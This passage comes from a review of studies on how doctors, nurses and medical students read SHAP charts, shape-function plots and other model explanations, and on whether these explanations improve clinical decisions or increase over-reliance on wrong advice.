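Most mistakes in reading values were trivial, such as rounding errors or reading the neighbouring step of the curve. The mistakes about shape matter more. A doctor who guesses a yes-or-no answer is right half of the time, so if the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, a score of 83% means they knew the answer to about two thirds of the statements. The median doctor was nevertheless "certain" of having understood the plots. Those with a research background were the most confident, although the specialists scored higher.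 With four doctors in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they read these plots.

The doctors did about as well on heat maps as on curves. This is consistent with the later review, in which the team threw out all five heat maps as uninterpretable. The physicians in that review could also read the heat maps but could not make medical sense of them. The choice of plots also helped, since the researchers picked heat maps that contained relevant medical information. They report that many of the others showed only a weak signal, with no clear peaks or relation to medical knowledge.

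After the reading tasks, each doctor decided whether the plot belonged in the model. Their reading scores had been similar, but their decisions agreed barely more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some doctors kept most of the plots and said they would treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. The researchers had expected low agreement because the question left so much room for judgement, but it still matters, because doctors are asked to read the plots so that they can decide which to keep.

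The test also left out some of what a reviewer needs. The plots omitted histograms and error bars for simplicity, but in the later Münster review, histograms revealed a change in how the hospital measured clotting time. Both value-reading tasks used a log-odds scale, so a doctor could get full marks without knowing how a given height on the curve affects a patient's probability of dying. Each statement concerned only one plot, but the model had separate curves for the total Glasgow Coma Scale score and for its components, so a reader would have to add up several plots to find the effect of a low coma score.

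The doctors complained in seven remarks about risks that fluctuate with small changes in the measurement, in seven about heat maps with a weak signal and no sharp borders, and in five about odd behaviour at extreme values. Their most frequent praise, in nine remarks, was that the plots were easy to use.

### Nurses and doctors reading SHAP values

*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for SHAP. The researchers tested 15 nurses and 15 "providers", an American term for doctors and other staff who diagnose and prescribe. Each person completed eight assessments using the sepsis test's interface, with and without SHAP values, for real patients. The researchers recorded whether participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly and whether they felt the values improved their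 understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result.

The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). They reported a better understanding in all 240, and all 30 preferred the interface with SHAP values.

This is good evidence that clinicians can read the display, but reading a SHAP chart for one patient can require only knowing which direction means higher risk and noticing which bars are longest. The tool appears to be the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes it as a random forest that uses up to 22 measurements and comes with interventional SHAP values. Such a model can contain interactions between measurements, so a nurse who correctly says that creatinine pushed the score up still can't tell from the chart what the score would be with a normal creatinine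 result.

The other two findings are weaker. People can feel they understand an explanation without understanding it. The clinicians compared SHAP only with no explanation, so their unanimous preference does not show that SHAP is better than a curve or a plain list of the patient's abnormal results. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat eight answers from one person as answers from eight people. If each person counts once, 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true share as low as 88%.

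People with a stake in the product worked on the study. Greg Watson is a senior machine learning scientist at Prenosis, the company behind the ImmunoScore, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rethinking sepsis diagnosis with biology driven insight*. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, describes how the test was developed. Four of its authors, including Watson, also wrote the SHAP study. Their involvement is a reason to want someone else to ask harder questions, though it does not make the answers wrong.

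### Naming the top feature and knowing what its number means

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students with an average age of 22, but no practising clinicians. Each participant read about four fictitious patients and saw each patient's risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer, calculated by a British regression tool called QCancer, along with an explanation of that risk.

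Some explanations were SHAP charts. The others used a simpler method called occlusion, which sets one predictor to the value of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Half of the participants compared SHAP charts with occlusion charts, and the other half compared SHAP charts with occlusion results written as text.

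One of the patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk is 31.9%. Occlusion gives difficulty swallowing 30.8 points, because the predicted risk without it would be 1.1%. Age gets 28.7 points, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7, appetite 11.3 and body mass index −2.2. Each value correctly shows how the predicted risk would change without that one predictor, but together they come to 108 points, for a risk of 31.9%. SHAP values would add up correctly but would not show how the risk would change without any one predictor.

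This difference arises partly because the researchers computed both SHAP and occlusion values in probability. If the regression simply adds its terms in log-odds, the two would be identical when computed in log-odds against the same healthy person, for the reason given in the section on models without interactions.

Participants first named the most important feature, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of four answers right. On a new page, they chose which of four sentences best described what a feature's percentage meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the chance that a typical participant chose correctly, converted from the reported odds.

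| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion | 24% | 39% |

Only the students, at 39%, did reliably better than guessing. So most people could identify the longest bar, but few could say what its length stood for, even though each chart they had just seen came with a sentence of explanation.

The question may have been unfair to SHAP. The correct answer was that the percentage is a representative importance relative to the baseline, based on different configurations of the other features. One of the wrong answers was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". That is nearly right, since SHAP values do divide up the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline, and a participant who understood this could easily have chosen it. The public's low score for occlusion is harder to explain this way, because the correct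 answer there plainly described changing one value.

The students' results suggest that the 98% in the sepsis study reflects how well clinicians pick out what a chart emphasises, which the students also did well. The sepsis clinicians did not have to choose between rival descriptions of a SHAP value, and there is no strong reason to expect that they would have done much better at this than the medical students.

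Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. They rated occlusion about half a point higher than SHAP on both. Rago and colleagues attributed much of this to format, because both groups found occlusion clearly easier to understand than SHAP charts only when it was presented as text. That explanation fits the ratings from the public, who scored occlusion text about a point higher than occlusion charts, but not those from the students, who scored the two formats almost the same. The researchers did not show SHAP values as text because they could not find a short wording that was both faithful and comprehensible, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of its presentation.

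### Data scientists using both displays

Data scientists, who are trained in statistics, also have trouble with these explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and co-workers observed 11 data scientists using InterpretML's GAM plots and the SHAP package, and surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much or used them for purposes they do not serve.

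This result is more credible because it was unwelcome to the team, which included Nori and Caruana, who helped to develop InterpretML. It also suggests caution about the Münster scores. The Münster doctors had just watched a video about the plots and had to judge statements that someone else had written, which is easier than describing a plot unaided. A doctor who sees a model's curves for the first time on a ward is in a position closer to that of the data scientists.

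### What clinicians prefer

SHAP usually wins when researchers ask clinicians to choose between explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The interviewees saw a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. They saw one patient's predicted risk with three explanations of it:

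- a SHAP bar chart
- a table of counterfactuals, which are altered blood values that would change the prediction
- a rule from Anchors, naming two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group

Twelve of the 15 interviewees ranked SHAP first, two chose Anchors and one chose the counterfactuals. The reasons were mostly speed and familiarity. Interviewees liked the bars, the colours and the quick overview, and ten said the chart agreed with their clinical judgement. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and in the chart it did.

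Seven of the 15 were also unclear at some point about what the SHAP chart showed. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation of the axis. Six people misread the counterfactual table, taking its rows for measurements over time when they were separate scenarios.

These rankings compare three explanations that differ in layout and amount of detail as well as in method. SHAP was shown as a coloured bar chart, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and Anchors as a line of text. Some complaints were about presentation, such as the number of digits in the table. Since format affected some of the ratings in the QCancer study, a graph of the counterfactuals might have ranked higher. Each method also had only one example, which explained a prediction that two senior cardiologists had checked for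 plausibility. Haas and colleagues recommend interpretable models such as GAMs over post-hoc explanations where feasible, but they did not show one to their interviewees.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) included a glass-box model, a Bayesian network, in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients. For each patient, they saw a prediction (hospital or home) and three explanations. One came from the Bayesian network, which links predictors in a diagram and attaches probabilities to the links. The other two, SHAP values and AraucanaXAI, explained a boosted-tree model. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision tree to cases similar to the patient's.

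The clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of reviews. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of theirs and emergency doctors in 44%. The emergency doctors liked the decision tree almost as much, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts they carry in their heads. The Bayesian network came last on both understandability and usefulness for making decisions, although it was the only one of the three that showed a model's own workings. Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked, and both spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and longer on the alternatives, though they often skipped the network.

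So a model that is readable in principle can still do worse than a post-hoc chart. This is weak evidence about GAMs, because a network diagram looks nothing like a set of curves, and Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video did not explain the diagram well enough. Preferences also varied a great deal among clinicians. The researchers paired clinicians with similar experience and gave both the same ten patients, and no pair reached even moderate agreement in rating any method.

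In the Pavia study, clinicians who had seen the explanations agreed with the predictions in 86 of 100 reviews, although the researchers had chosen patients so that half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions.

The explanations may not be responsible for all of the agreement with wrong predictions. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic, and a clinician might reasonably disagree with that decision. Judging by the think-aloud sessions, many of these patients seem to have been borderline. The five correct predictions always came first, which gave clinicians time to build trust in the model. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the patients without explanations, so the study cannot show whether agreement would have been lower without them. It does show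 that clinicians liked the explanations and rated them as helpful for making the right decision, while accepting many predictions that did not match the record.

### What clinicians mean by "useful"

Haas and colleagues asked the interviewees what they could learn from each explanation about the reliability of the prediction. Nine of the 15 answered favourably for SHAP. However, a SHAP chart contains no information about reliability. It divides a wrong prediction among the model's inputs in the same way as a correct one, and it has no error bars. Some interviewees may have meant that they could check the reasons against their own knowledge, which is a sensible use of the chart, but a bad prediction can come with a plausible list of reasons.

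Twelve interviewees also liked how they could act on the SHAP chart. One cardiologist would consider it when setting drug doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating low haemoglobin is good practice with or without a model, but the chart shows only that haemoglobin changed the model's output. Treating the value may not help the patient, as the section on correlated predictors explained.

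The interviewees noticed this danger much more in the counterfactual table. One cardiologist warned that it might lead someone to give a transfusion to raise haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step, and noticed that it suggested a sodium value no patient could survive. A doctor could make the same mistake with the SHAP chart, where a long red bar for low haemoglobin also looks like something to correct. The table states the specific change, so a doctor can see that it is absurd. Counterfactuals may therefore have received lower ratings because they made visible a weakness that SHAP shares.

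Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a system for checking and deploying heart-disease models, described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*. They also had ten clinicians review three patients each and score the explanations from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Explanation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP summary plot | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual statements | 4.2 | 0.6 |
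| LIME | 3.1 | 0.8 |

With ten raters, the gap of 0.3 between SHAP and the counterfactuals could easily be chance, although LIME was clearly less popular. The comparison is also uneven, because a summary plot describes the whole model and LIME describes one patient. One counterfactual was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%, and a clinician praised such statements, saying "I can tell the patient what to change". The statement describes how the model's output changes when someone enters a lower cholesterol value. The clinician took it as advice for a patient, and the study recorded this as an advantage of the method.

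Panels like the one of four experts in Dingle's thesis are common, but many papers do less. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

When researchers ask clinicians whether explanations are useful, the answer is nearly always yes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies of explanations for scans and other medical images. Of 22 explicit assessments of usefulness, 20 were positive and two were mixed. The review concludes that clinicians consistently see value in explanations. But the question may do little to separate useful explanations from useless ones, because people who volunteer for a study of AI explanations and have just spent half an hour with the developers are unlikely to call the result useless. Rankings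 are more informative because they force a choice. Of the 18 imaging studies that included a ranking, 14 had a clear favourite, but the favourite differed between studies.

High ratings also do not establish how clinicians will act on a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that explanations generally raised clinicians' confidence in an AI that recommends treatments, but they still followed some parts of its advice and rejected or delayed others.

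### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Every study covered so far gave clinicians either one SHAP chart per prediction or different kinds of explanation that they could treat as complementary. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care, and showed them explanations that contradicted each other, as the computational tests described earlier often found.

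The interviewees saw a prototype that warns, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition is likely to set off the hospital's early-warning score. The researchers chose two real patients for whom the warning was correct and showed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, while the other method did not include it in its top three. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

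The conflicts did not trouble the interviewees much. A senior doctor said that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Six of the 14 indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because the staff have to find out what is wrong with the patient anyway.

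This attitude makes sense for this kind of alert. Twelve interviewees saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, and at the bedside they can measure blood pressure and breathing rate themselves. They would examine the same patient whichever list of factors they had read. This reasoning applies less well to a model that predicts readmission or kidney injury, because nothing at the bedside can confirm the prediction on the day.

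Three interviewees warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, including the senior doctor who did not mind disagreement between methods. Twelve said that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. One doctor found one of the two methods more sensible because it "fits with my ground truth". Some of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues studied chose between conflicting explanations in much the same way. Anyone who chooses this way risks rejecting an accurate explanation of a mistaken model.

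Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate some disagreement between explanations as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations remain clinically meaningful. This conclusion depends largely on the prediction being accurate. The researchers used only correct alerts, so that interviewees would not dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation. When an alert is correct, either explanation leads to the right action, but on a ward nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct. During a false alarm, a nurse might use the listed factors to decide whether to go to the bedside, and two methods that list different factors could then lead to different decisions.

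## Experiments on clinicians' decisions

An explanation shown beside a wrong alert could help a clinician notice the mistake or make it more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation.

### Accepting advice and deciding well

Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short written patient cases. In a before-and-after design, a clinician decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. When the decision is a number, researchers often summarise the change as the weight of advice:

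$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

If a surgeon plans to have 2 units of blood ready for an operation, the tool recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5, the weight of advice is 0.75, because the surgeon moved 3 of the 4 units toward the recommendation. A weight of 0 means that the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means that the surgeon adopted it in full. The formula does not include the number of units the patient needed. If the patient needed 2, the surgeon would have done better to ignore the advice, which would have given a weight of 0. The weight is also undefined when the clinician and the tool agree from the start, so it leaves out every case in which the advice confirms a mistake the clinician had already made.

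To measure whether decisions are good, researchers need a correct answer for each case, usually the patient's recorded outcome or the judgment of an expert panel. They also need cases in which the tool is wrong, and many include such cases on purpose. Suppose a tool is right in 8 of 10 cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 7, including 1 of the 2 that the tool gets wrong. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow the tool every time, the doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the doctor has stopped checking the tool and now misses the error they used to catch.

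An experiment must also show some clinicians the prediction alone to isolate the effect of the explanation. Comparing unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both a prediction and its explanation measures only their combined effect. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 physicians estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, then gave each physician a computed probability from one of two systems, only one of which explained its output.

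Many studies are small, so researchers often test every clinician under every condition. This "within-subject" design cancels out differences in skill between people, but the effects of practice and tiredness can be mistaken for effects of the display. Researchers usually address this by counterbalancing, or giving different clinicians the conditions in different orders.

### Low oxygen in surgery and the choice of antidepressants

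In 2018, Scott Lundberg and co-workers published one of the first tests of Shapley-based explanations on doctors. Their system, trained on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations, estimated the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would soon fall too low and listed the factors behind the estimate. Anaesthetists predicted these events better with the system than without it. The researchers estimated that anaesthetists who currently anticipate 15% of such events could anticipate 30% with its help.

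The experiment measured the accuracy of anaesthetists' predictions, which is more informative than whether they liked the display. But they saw the risk estimate and the explanation together. A good model's risk estimate alone would also have improved their predictions, perhaps by just as much, so the experiment supports the use of the system as a whole but doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

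In 2021, Maia Jacobs and co-workers ran an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. Some vignettes came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several forms of explanation, and others came with no recommendation. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Clinicians were not significantly more accurate with recommendations than without them. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that gave limited but easily understood information.

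Jacobs and co-workers varied more factors than Lundberg's team, including the form of the explanation and whether the advice was right. Clinicians' accuracy dropped when the advice was wrong, but this drop is relative to decisions made with no recommendation, so it combines the effects of the wrong advice and its explanation. The finding does show that a short, readable explanation is not enough to make clinicians reject bad advice.

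### Blood orders with and without SHAP

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports the most direct test of how a SHAP display affects treatment decisions. In a counterbalanced design, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations worked through vignettes in sets of six, deciding before and after they saw the tool's advice. The advice gave the result only, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

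The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice and used standard questionnaires for trust, satisfaction with the explanation, and usability. Higher scores are better on all the questionnaires, and the usability scale runs from 0 to 100.

| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
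| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

When shown only the tool's result, clinicians moved on average halfway from their own decision towards the tool's. They moved about 60% of the way when SHAP was added, and nearly three quarters of the way when the clinical interpretation was added too. The other scores rose in the same order, and clinicians who trusted the tool more also accepted more of its advice. The extra material did not make the tool seem harder to use, as clinicians rated all three versions almost exactly 2 out of 5 for unnecessary complexity.

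None of these outcomes measures whether the blood orders were right. The results in the table are an improvement only if the advice was better than the clinicians' first decisions; if it was worse, the version with the highest scores did the most damage. The correlation between trust and acceptance cannot establish whether the advice was good, because people who trust bad advice also accept it.

Faculty members were the most reluctant to follow the result alone, with a weight of advice of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents. With SHAP and the clinical interpretation, both groups reached 0.73. The explanations may have helped experienced doctors see that the advice was good, or they may have overcome doubts that were justified. In emergency medicine, acceptance rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 when the interpretation was added. In surgical departments, it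 went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, changes small enough to be due to chance. The groups were small, but these figures suggest that the SHAP chart had little effect on the surgeons.

The experiment also never showed clinicians the clinical interpretation without a SHAP chart, so the text alone might have raised acceptance just as much. The medical students in the QCancer study could find the longest bar in a chart but mostly could not say what its length meant, so it makes sense that clinicians welcomed a sentence explaining it. However, a more persuasive interpretation is not necessarily more accurate, and one written in clinical terms could easily present a SHAP value as a causal effect.

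### Sending the wrong patients home

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested CORONET, their tool for helping staff decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. It uses a random forest to give a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other health professionals each decided on ten invented patients, and the researchers deliberately included wrong advice. For the first five patients, participants saw the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a scatter plot that placed the patient among earlier patients with known outcomes.

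The explanations did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding of the model. Six people found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions when it came with explanations, and six found it less helpful. The improvement closest to significance was in whether the tool helped when participants felt unsure (p = 0.056), which just over half rated higher with explanations.

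CORONET recommended discharge for two patients who needed admission for reasons it does not account for. One, called Daniel in the study, had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous release of cell contents after chemotherapy. The other, Christine, had recently had chemotherapy. When the model was right, about 88% of decisions matched the expert panel's. For Daniel, whose case came with the score alone, 15 of the 23 participants followed the recommendation to discharge. For Christine, whose case came with the explanation, 11 did.

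Those two figures are too little evidence to conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance. Daniel and Christine have different problems, and everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the explained cases always came after five rounds of practice. The figures also differ by only four people. Even if exactly four participants changed their behaviour, all for the better, a split that lopsided in either direction would arise by chance one time in eight.

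The evidence of over-reliance has a similar weakness, because no participant made a decision about a patient without the tool. Wysocki and colleagues argue that the ten cases were about equally difficult, which makes the wrong advice the most likely reason for the poor decisions on Daniel and Christine. But some participants might have sent Daniel home even without the tool's advice.

With the explanation, the median decision took 38 seconds when the participant agreed with the tool and 84 seconds when they disagreed. With the score alone, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds. Wysocki and colleagues interpret the quick agreement as a sign of confirmation bias, in which people use the explanation to support what they already think, and the slow disagreement as a sign that explanations make people reflect before overriding a model. Both interpretations are plausible, but a slow decision can still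 be wrong. The participants were also in a hurry, and nine spent less than six minutes on all ten patients.

The choice of wrong cases shows a limit that no display of the model can remove. SHAP divides a score among the model's predictors, which do not include chemotherapy, so a patient whose danger comes from recent chemotherapy gets no bar for it. Shape functions would have had the same gap, because a GAM has no curve for a predictor it lacks. A reader could notice what is missing from the list of predictors, but only by knowing what should be there. In such cases, a plain statement that the tool does not account for cancer emergencies would probably help more than either plot.

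### Negotiating with sepsis advice

Many treatment decisions have several parts, so a single acceptance score would hide cases where clinicians accept only part of an AI's advice. In their 2023 study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, Sivaraman, Bukowski and co-workers called it "negotiation" when clinicians followed some parts of an AI's sepsis advice and rejected or delayed others.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI display as a set of separate pieces of information, or cues, each of which can affect a different step in a doctor's thinking. A risk score, a list of the patient's unusual features and the mere mention of a treatment are all cues. The researchers built seven displays from eight cues. They asked 25 physicians, who had finished residency and were training in intensive care, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated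 sepsis patients from the MIMIC-IV database. Each physician had an AI display for three patients and none for the fourth.

Physicians were more likely to consider a treatment when a display mentioned it. One patient, a man in his seventies, had been in intensive care for two days and might have had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered them. The displays presented different information about diuretics, so this effect came largely from mentioning the option.

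Two of the cues described the patient's features. One listed the features the patient shared most consistently with the 100 most similar patients in the data, and it had no visible influence on anyone. The other listed the features most unusual compared with those patients, and it affected decisions. For a woman in her sixties, it listed a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, although her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this cue spent extra time on the contradiction, decided that the valve problem had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without a display gave her more than a litre.

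These cues describe how the patient differs from others, whereas SHAP values describe what drove a prediction. A SHAP chart partly does the same as the cues, since a value close to average usually gets a short bar. The result suggests that clinicians get more from a display that highlights an anomaly than from one that repeats what is typical. It does not show that the extra fluid was good for the patient, because sepsis often has no single right treatment and the researchers did not score the decisions. The AI would have advised the opposite in this case.

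The recordings also showed a route to over-reliance that acceptance scores would not detect. Some recommendations surprised the physicians, who then thought up new medical reasons for them and agreed with the AI. A good second opinion sometimes works this way, but a clever doctor can also find a justification for bad advice. The Münster team that reviewed curves in a readmission model noticed its members inventing explanations in much the same way. Several physicians said they wanted to form their own view of a patient before looking at any cue, which would at least give them something to compare the cue with.

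### Scepticism and experience

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested whether a richer display helps clinicians catch errors. Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians and seven nurses or paramedics, judged patients' sepsis risk with two versions of the same system. The "explanatory" version gave a fixed summary of the most important features with a written clinical interpretation. The "exploratory" version let the user question the model interactively. Each clinician saw three patients per version, and the system was wrong about one of the three.

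Average accuracy after seeing the AI was 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive version, a difference of one decision with 17 people and three cases each. The fixed summary was easier to use, faster and less tiring.

Clinicians moved towards the system's answer whether or not it was correct, so their accuracy rose on the cases it got right and fell on those it got wrong. The largest fall was 40 percentage points, on a false alarm in the interactive version. Because two thirds of the predictions were correct, the gains cancelled the losses in the average.

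Fredriksdotter and colleagues also looked at how many clinicians resisted the wrong prediction. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Clinicians | Fixed summary | Interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| With intensive-care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| With less experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

The whole difference between the two versions comes from three of the less-experienced clinicians. The researchers planned their main comparisons in advance and did not run significance tests on the split by experience, so this worrying pattern is worth testing again but is not an established effect. People's confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they used the interactive version, with no matching gain in accuracy. One might expect interactive tools to make users more critical, because they let people see what the model would predict if a value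 were different, which a SHAP chart cannot show.

The split by experience also appears to conflict with the blood-order experiment, where faculty members ended up as willing to follow the explained advice as residents were. Both results could be right, because the sepsis clinicians faced advice that was known to be wrong, while the blood-order results do not separate good advice from bad. Experienced doctors might readily accept explained advice when it is sound but reject it when it is not. Testing this would require an experiment that includes both kinds of advice.

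Neither version of the sepsis system showed the prediction alone, so the study only compared two explanations. The Pavia study described earlier also had no prediction-only condition. A fair amount of the apparent over-reliance on explanations could therefore be over-reliance on predictions.

### Eight versions of SHAP, and no gain in accuracy

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews in which people saw a model's risk score and decided whether a case was risky. One condition had no explanation. In the others, people also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short automatically generated sentences about them. The researchers computed the attributions with eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in hidden predictors, and kept everything else on the screen the same.

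The participants and datasets limit how far these results apply to medicine. The researchers report no clinicians among the 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. Four of the five datasets concern loans, income or card fraud. The fifth uses six measurements to predict risk in pregnancy, and the people who reviewed those cases were not recruited for medical knowledge. About two thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values, unlike most hospital staff.

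None of the eight versions of SHAP made decisions reliably more accurate or faster than no explanation, but several raised confidence. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% higher than with no explanation for observational SHAP, which also credits correlated predictors, and 55% higher for a version that compares the case with altered copies that would get a different result. For the interventional version, which most software computes, they were 11% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. So the claim that explanations inflate confidence holds much more for some versions of SHAP than for others.

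The choice of version made no practical difference, but it changed how confident people felt. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether the usual computational tests of explanations predict how people respond. Scores for faithfulness and similar properties were not positively associated with people's confidence or with how clear they found an explanation. Explanations that gave most of the credit to a few predictors were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common belief that short explanations are more reassuring.

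People's decisions were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far from the truth. This is consistent with people following the model, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

### Wrong advice about images and text

The largest recent experiment on wrong advice used photographs of skin. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heat map on the photograph, similar photographs, and a paragraph written by a language model. Among 623 members of the public telling melanomas from moles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points when it came alone and by 21.1 points when it came with the written paragraph. The 153 primary-care doctors, who had a harder task, lost almost no accuracy when the advice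 was wrong. This may be partly because their first diagnosis without advice was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little accuracy to lose.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 preprint, their gain was 8.1 points larger with the prediction alone than with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The finding about the order of events is more useful for designing displays. The share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher among those who saw the AI's advice and written explanation before deciding for themselves than among those who decided first.

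Medical students may be more vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. After a misleading explanation, the students' confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right.

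These experiments tested both pictures and written explanations, and fluent text can mislead in ways that a bar chart cannot. A SHAP value is a correct calculation about the model even when the model is wrong, but a language model asked to justify a wrong diagnosis may describe features that are barely present in the photograph. The clinical interpretation in the blood-order experiment falls between the two because it explains a calculation in words.

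Few published studies test for harm of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 imaging studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on decisions. Twenty-three reported a positive effect, six mixed results, four no effect and one a negative effect. Only six measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

### The missing comparison of SHAP with shape functions

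No experiment seems to have recorded clinicians' decisions after showing them the same model both as SHAP values and as shape functions. The Pavia study comes closest, but it changed the model along with the display.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost to predict whether men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. Its average predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage got worse, which made no sense to clinicians. With help from five clinicians, the researchers chose nine predictors, including age, stage and the tumour marker PSA, for which survival should never improve as the value rises. They then trained a second version with this rule built in. On the full data, both versions had an AUROC of 0.77.

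Six clinicians then tried to tell the two kinds of model apart. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw a SHAP bar chart from each model, showing the five most important predictors, and picked the chart that seemed to show the better prediction. For this test, the researchers trained the models on only 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds were about equally accurate but behaved differently. The further apart the two sets of SHAP values were, the more often clinicians chose the model with the rule, with the odds rising by about 34% per unit of distance (p = 0.03).

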